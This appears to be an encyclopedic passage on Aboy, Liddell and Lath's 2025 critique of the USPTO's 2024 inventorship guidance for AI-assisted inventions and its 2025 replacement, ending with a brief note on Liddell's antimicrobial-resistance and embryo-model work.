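In 2025 Aboy, Liddell and Lath turned from programs as inventions to inventions that people make with the help of AI. Under US law, only a human being can be an inventor. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance on how this rule applied to people who had used AI. The guidance required a person to have made a "significant contribution" to the conception of the invention, and took its test from *Pannu v Iolab*, a 1998 case about which members of a human team count as joint inventors.

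Suppose a chemist asks a program for molecules that will block a certain protein, and it suggests one that works. She chose the problem and recognised the answer, but the program came up with the molecule. Under the 2024 guidance, whether she counted as an inventor depended largely on how specific her request was, whether she changed the result, and whether she built the program for this purpose. "Inventorship in the age of AI" questioned whether anyone can reliably separate a specific prompt from a general one, and whether *Pannu* was the right case to borrow from. It also asked whether her contribution had to exceed what an ordinary skilled chemist would have done. The paper found the guidance ambiguous enough to cause considerable legal uncertainty, according to the Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences, and likely to need revision.

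They also had a larger worry that, as AI does more of the inventing, more inventions will have no human inventor and so no patent, which could discourage investment, particularly in drug development. This prediction assumes that patents attract the investment. The interviews and patent maps on gene tests were attempts to check the same assumption.

The USPTO withdrew all of its 2024 guidance on 26 November 2025, in *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025). It considers AI a tool like any other and said that the ordinary test of inventorship applies whether or not anyone used AI. According to Baker Botts' *USPTO publishes new inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, a person who worked alone with AI must have formed a definite and complete idea of the invention in her own mind. *Pannu* now matters only for dividing credit among several people. Garg and Chagoya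 Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, treated the new guidance as current in March 2026.

Aboy, Liddell and Lath were therefore right that the guidance would not last, and the office dropped the use of *Pannu* they had questioned. The office cited long-standing precedent and an executive order on American leadership in AI, and there is no sign that their article caused the change. Lanza (2025), in *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance On Inventorship For AI-Assisted Inventions*, expects the new approach to make it easier to establish a human inventor. The office also presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so the chemist may well get her patent if nobody challenges it. If somebody does, she still has to show that she conceived the molecule, even though a program suggested it.

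### Antibiotics and embryos

Besides her work on AI and patents, Liddell has published several articles on antimicrobial resistance with the political scientist Isaac Weldon and others, including one in 2025 on nine policies that governments could borrow from environmental protection. She also co-wrote the 2024 code of practice on embryo models.
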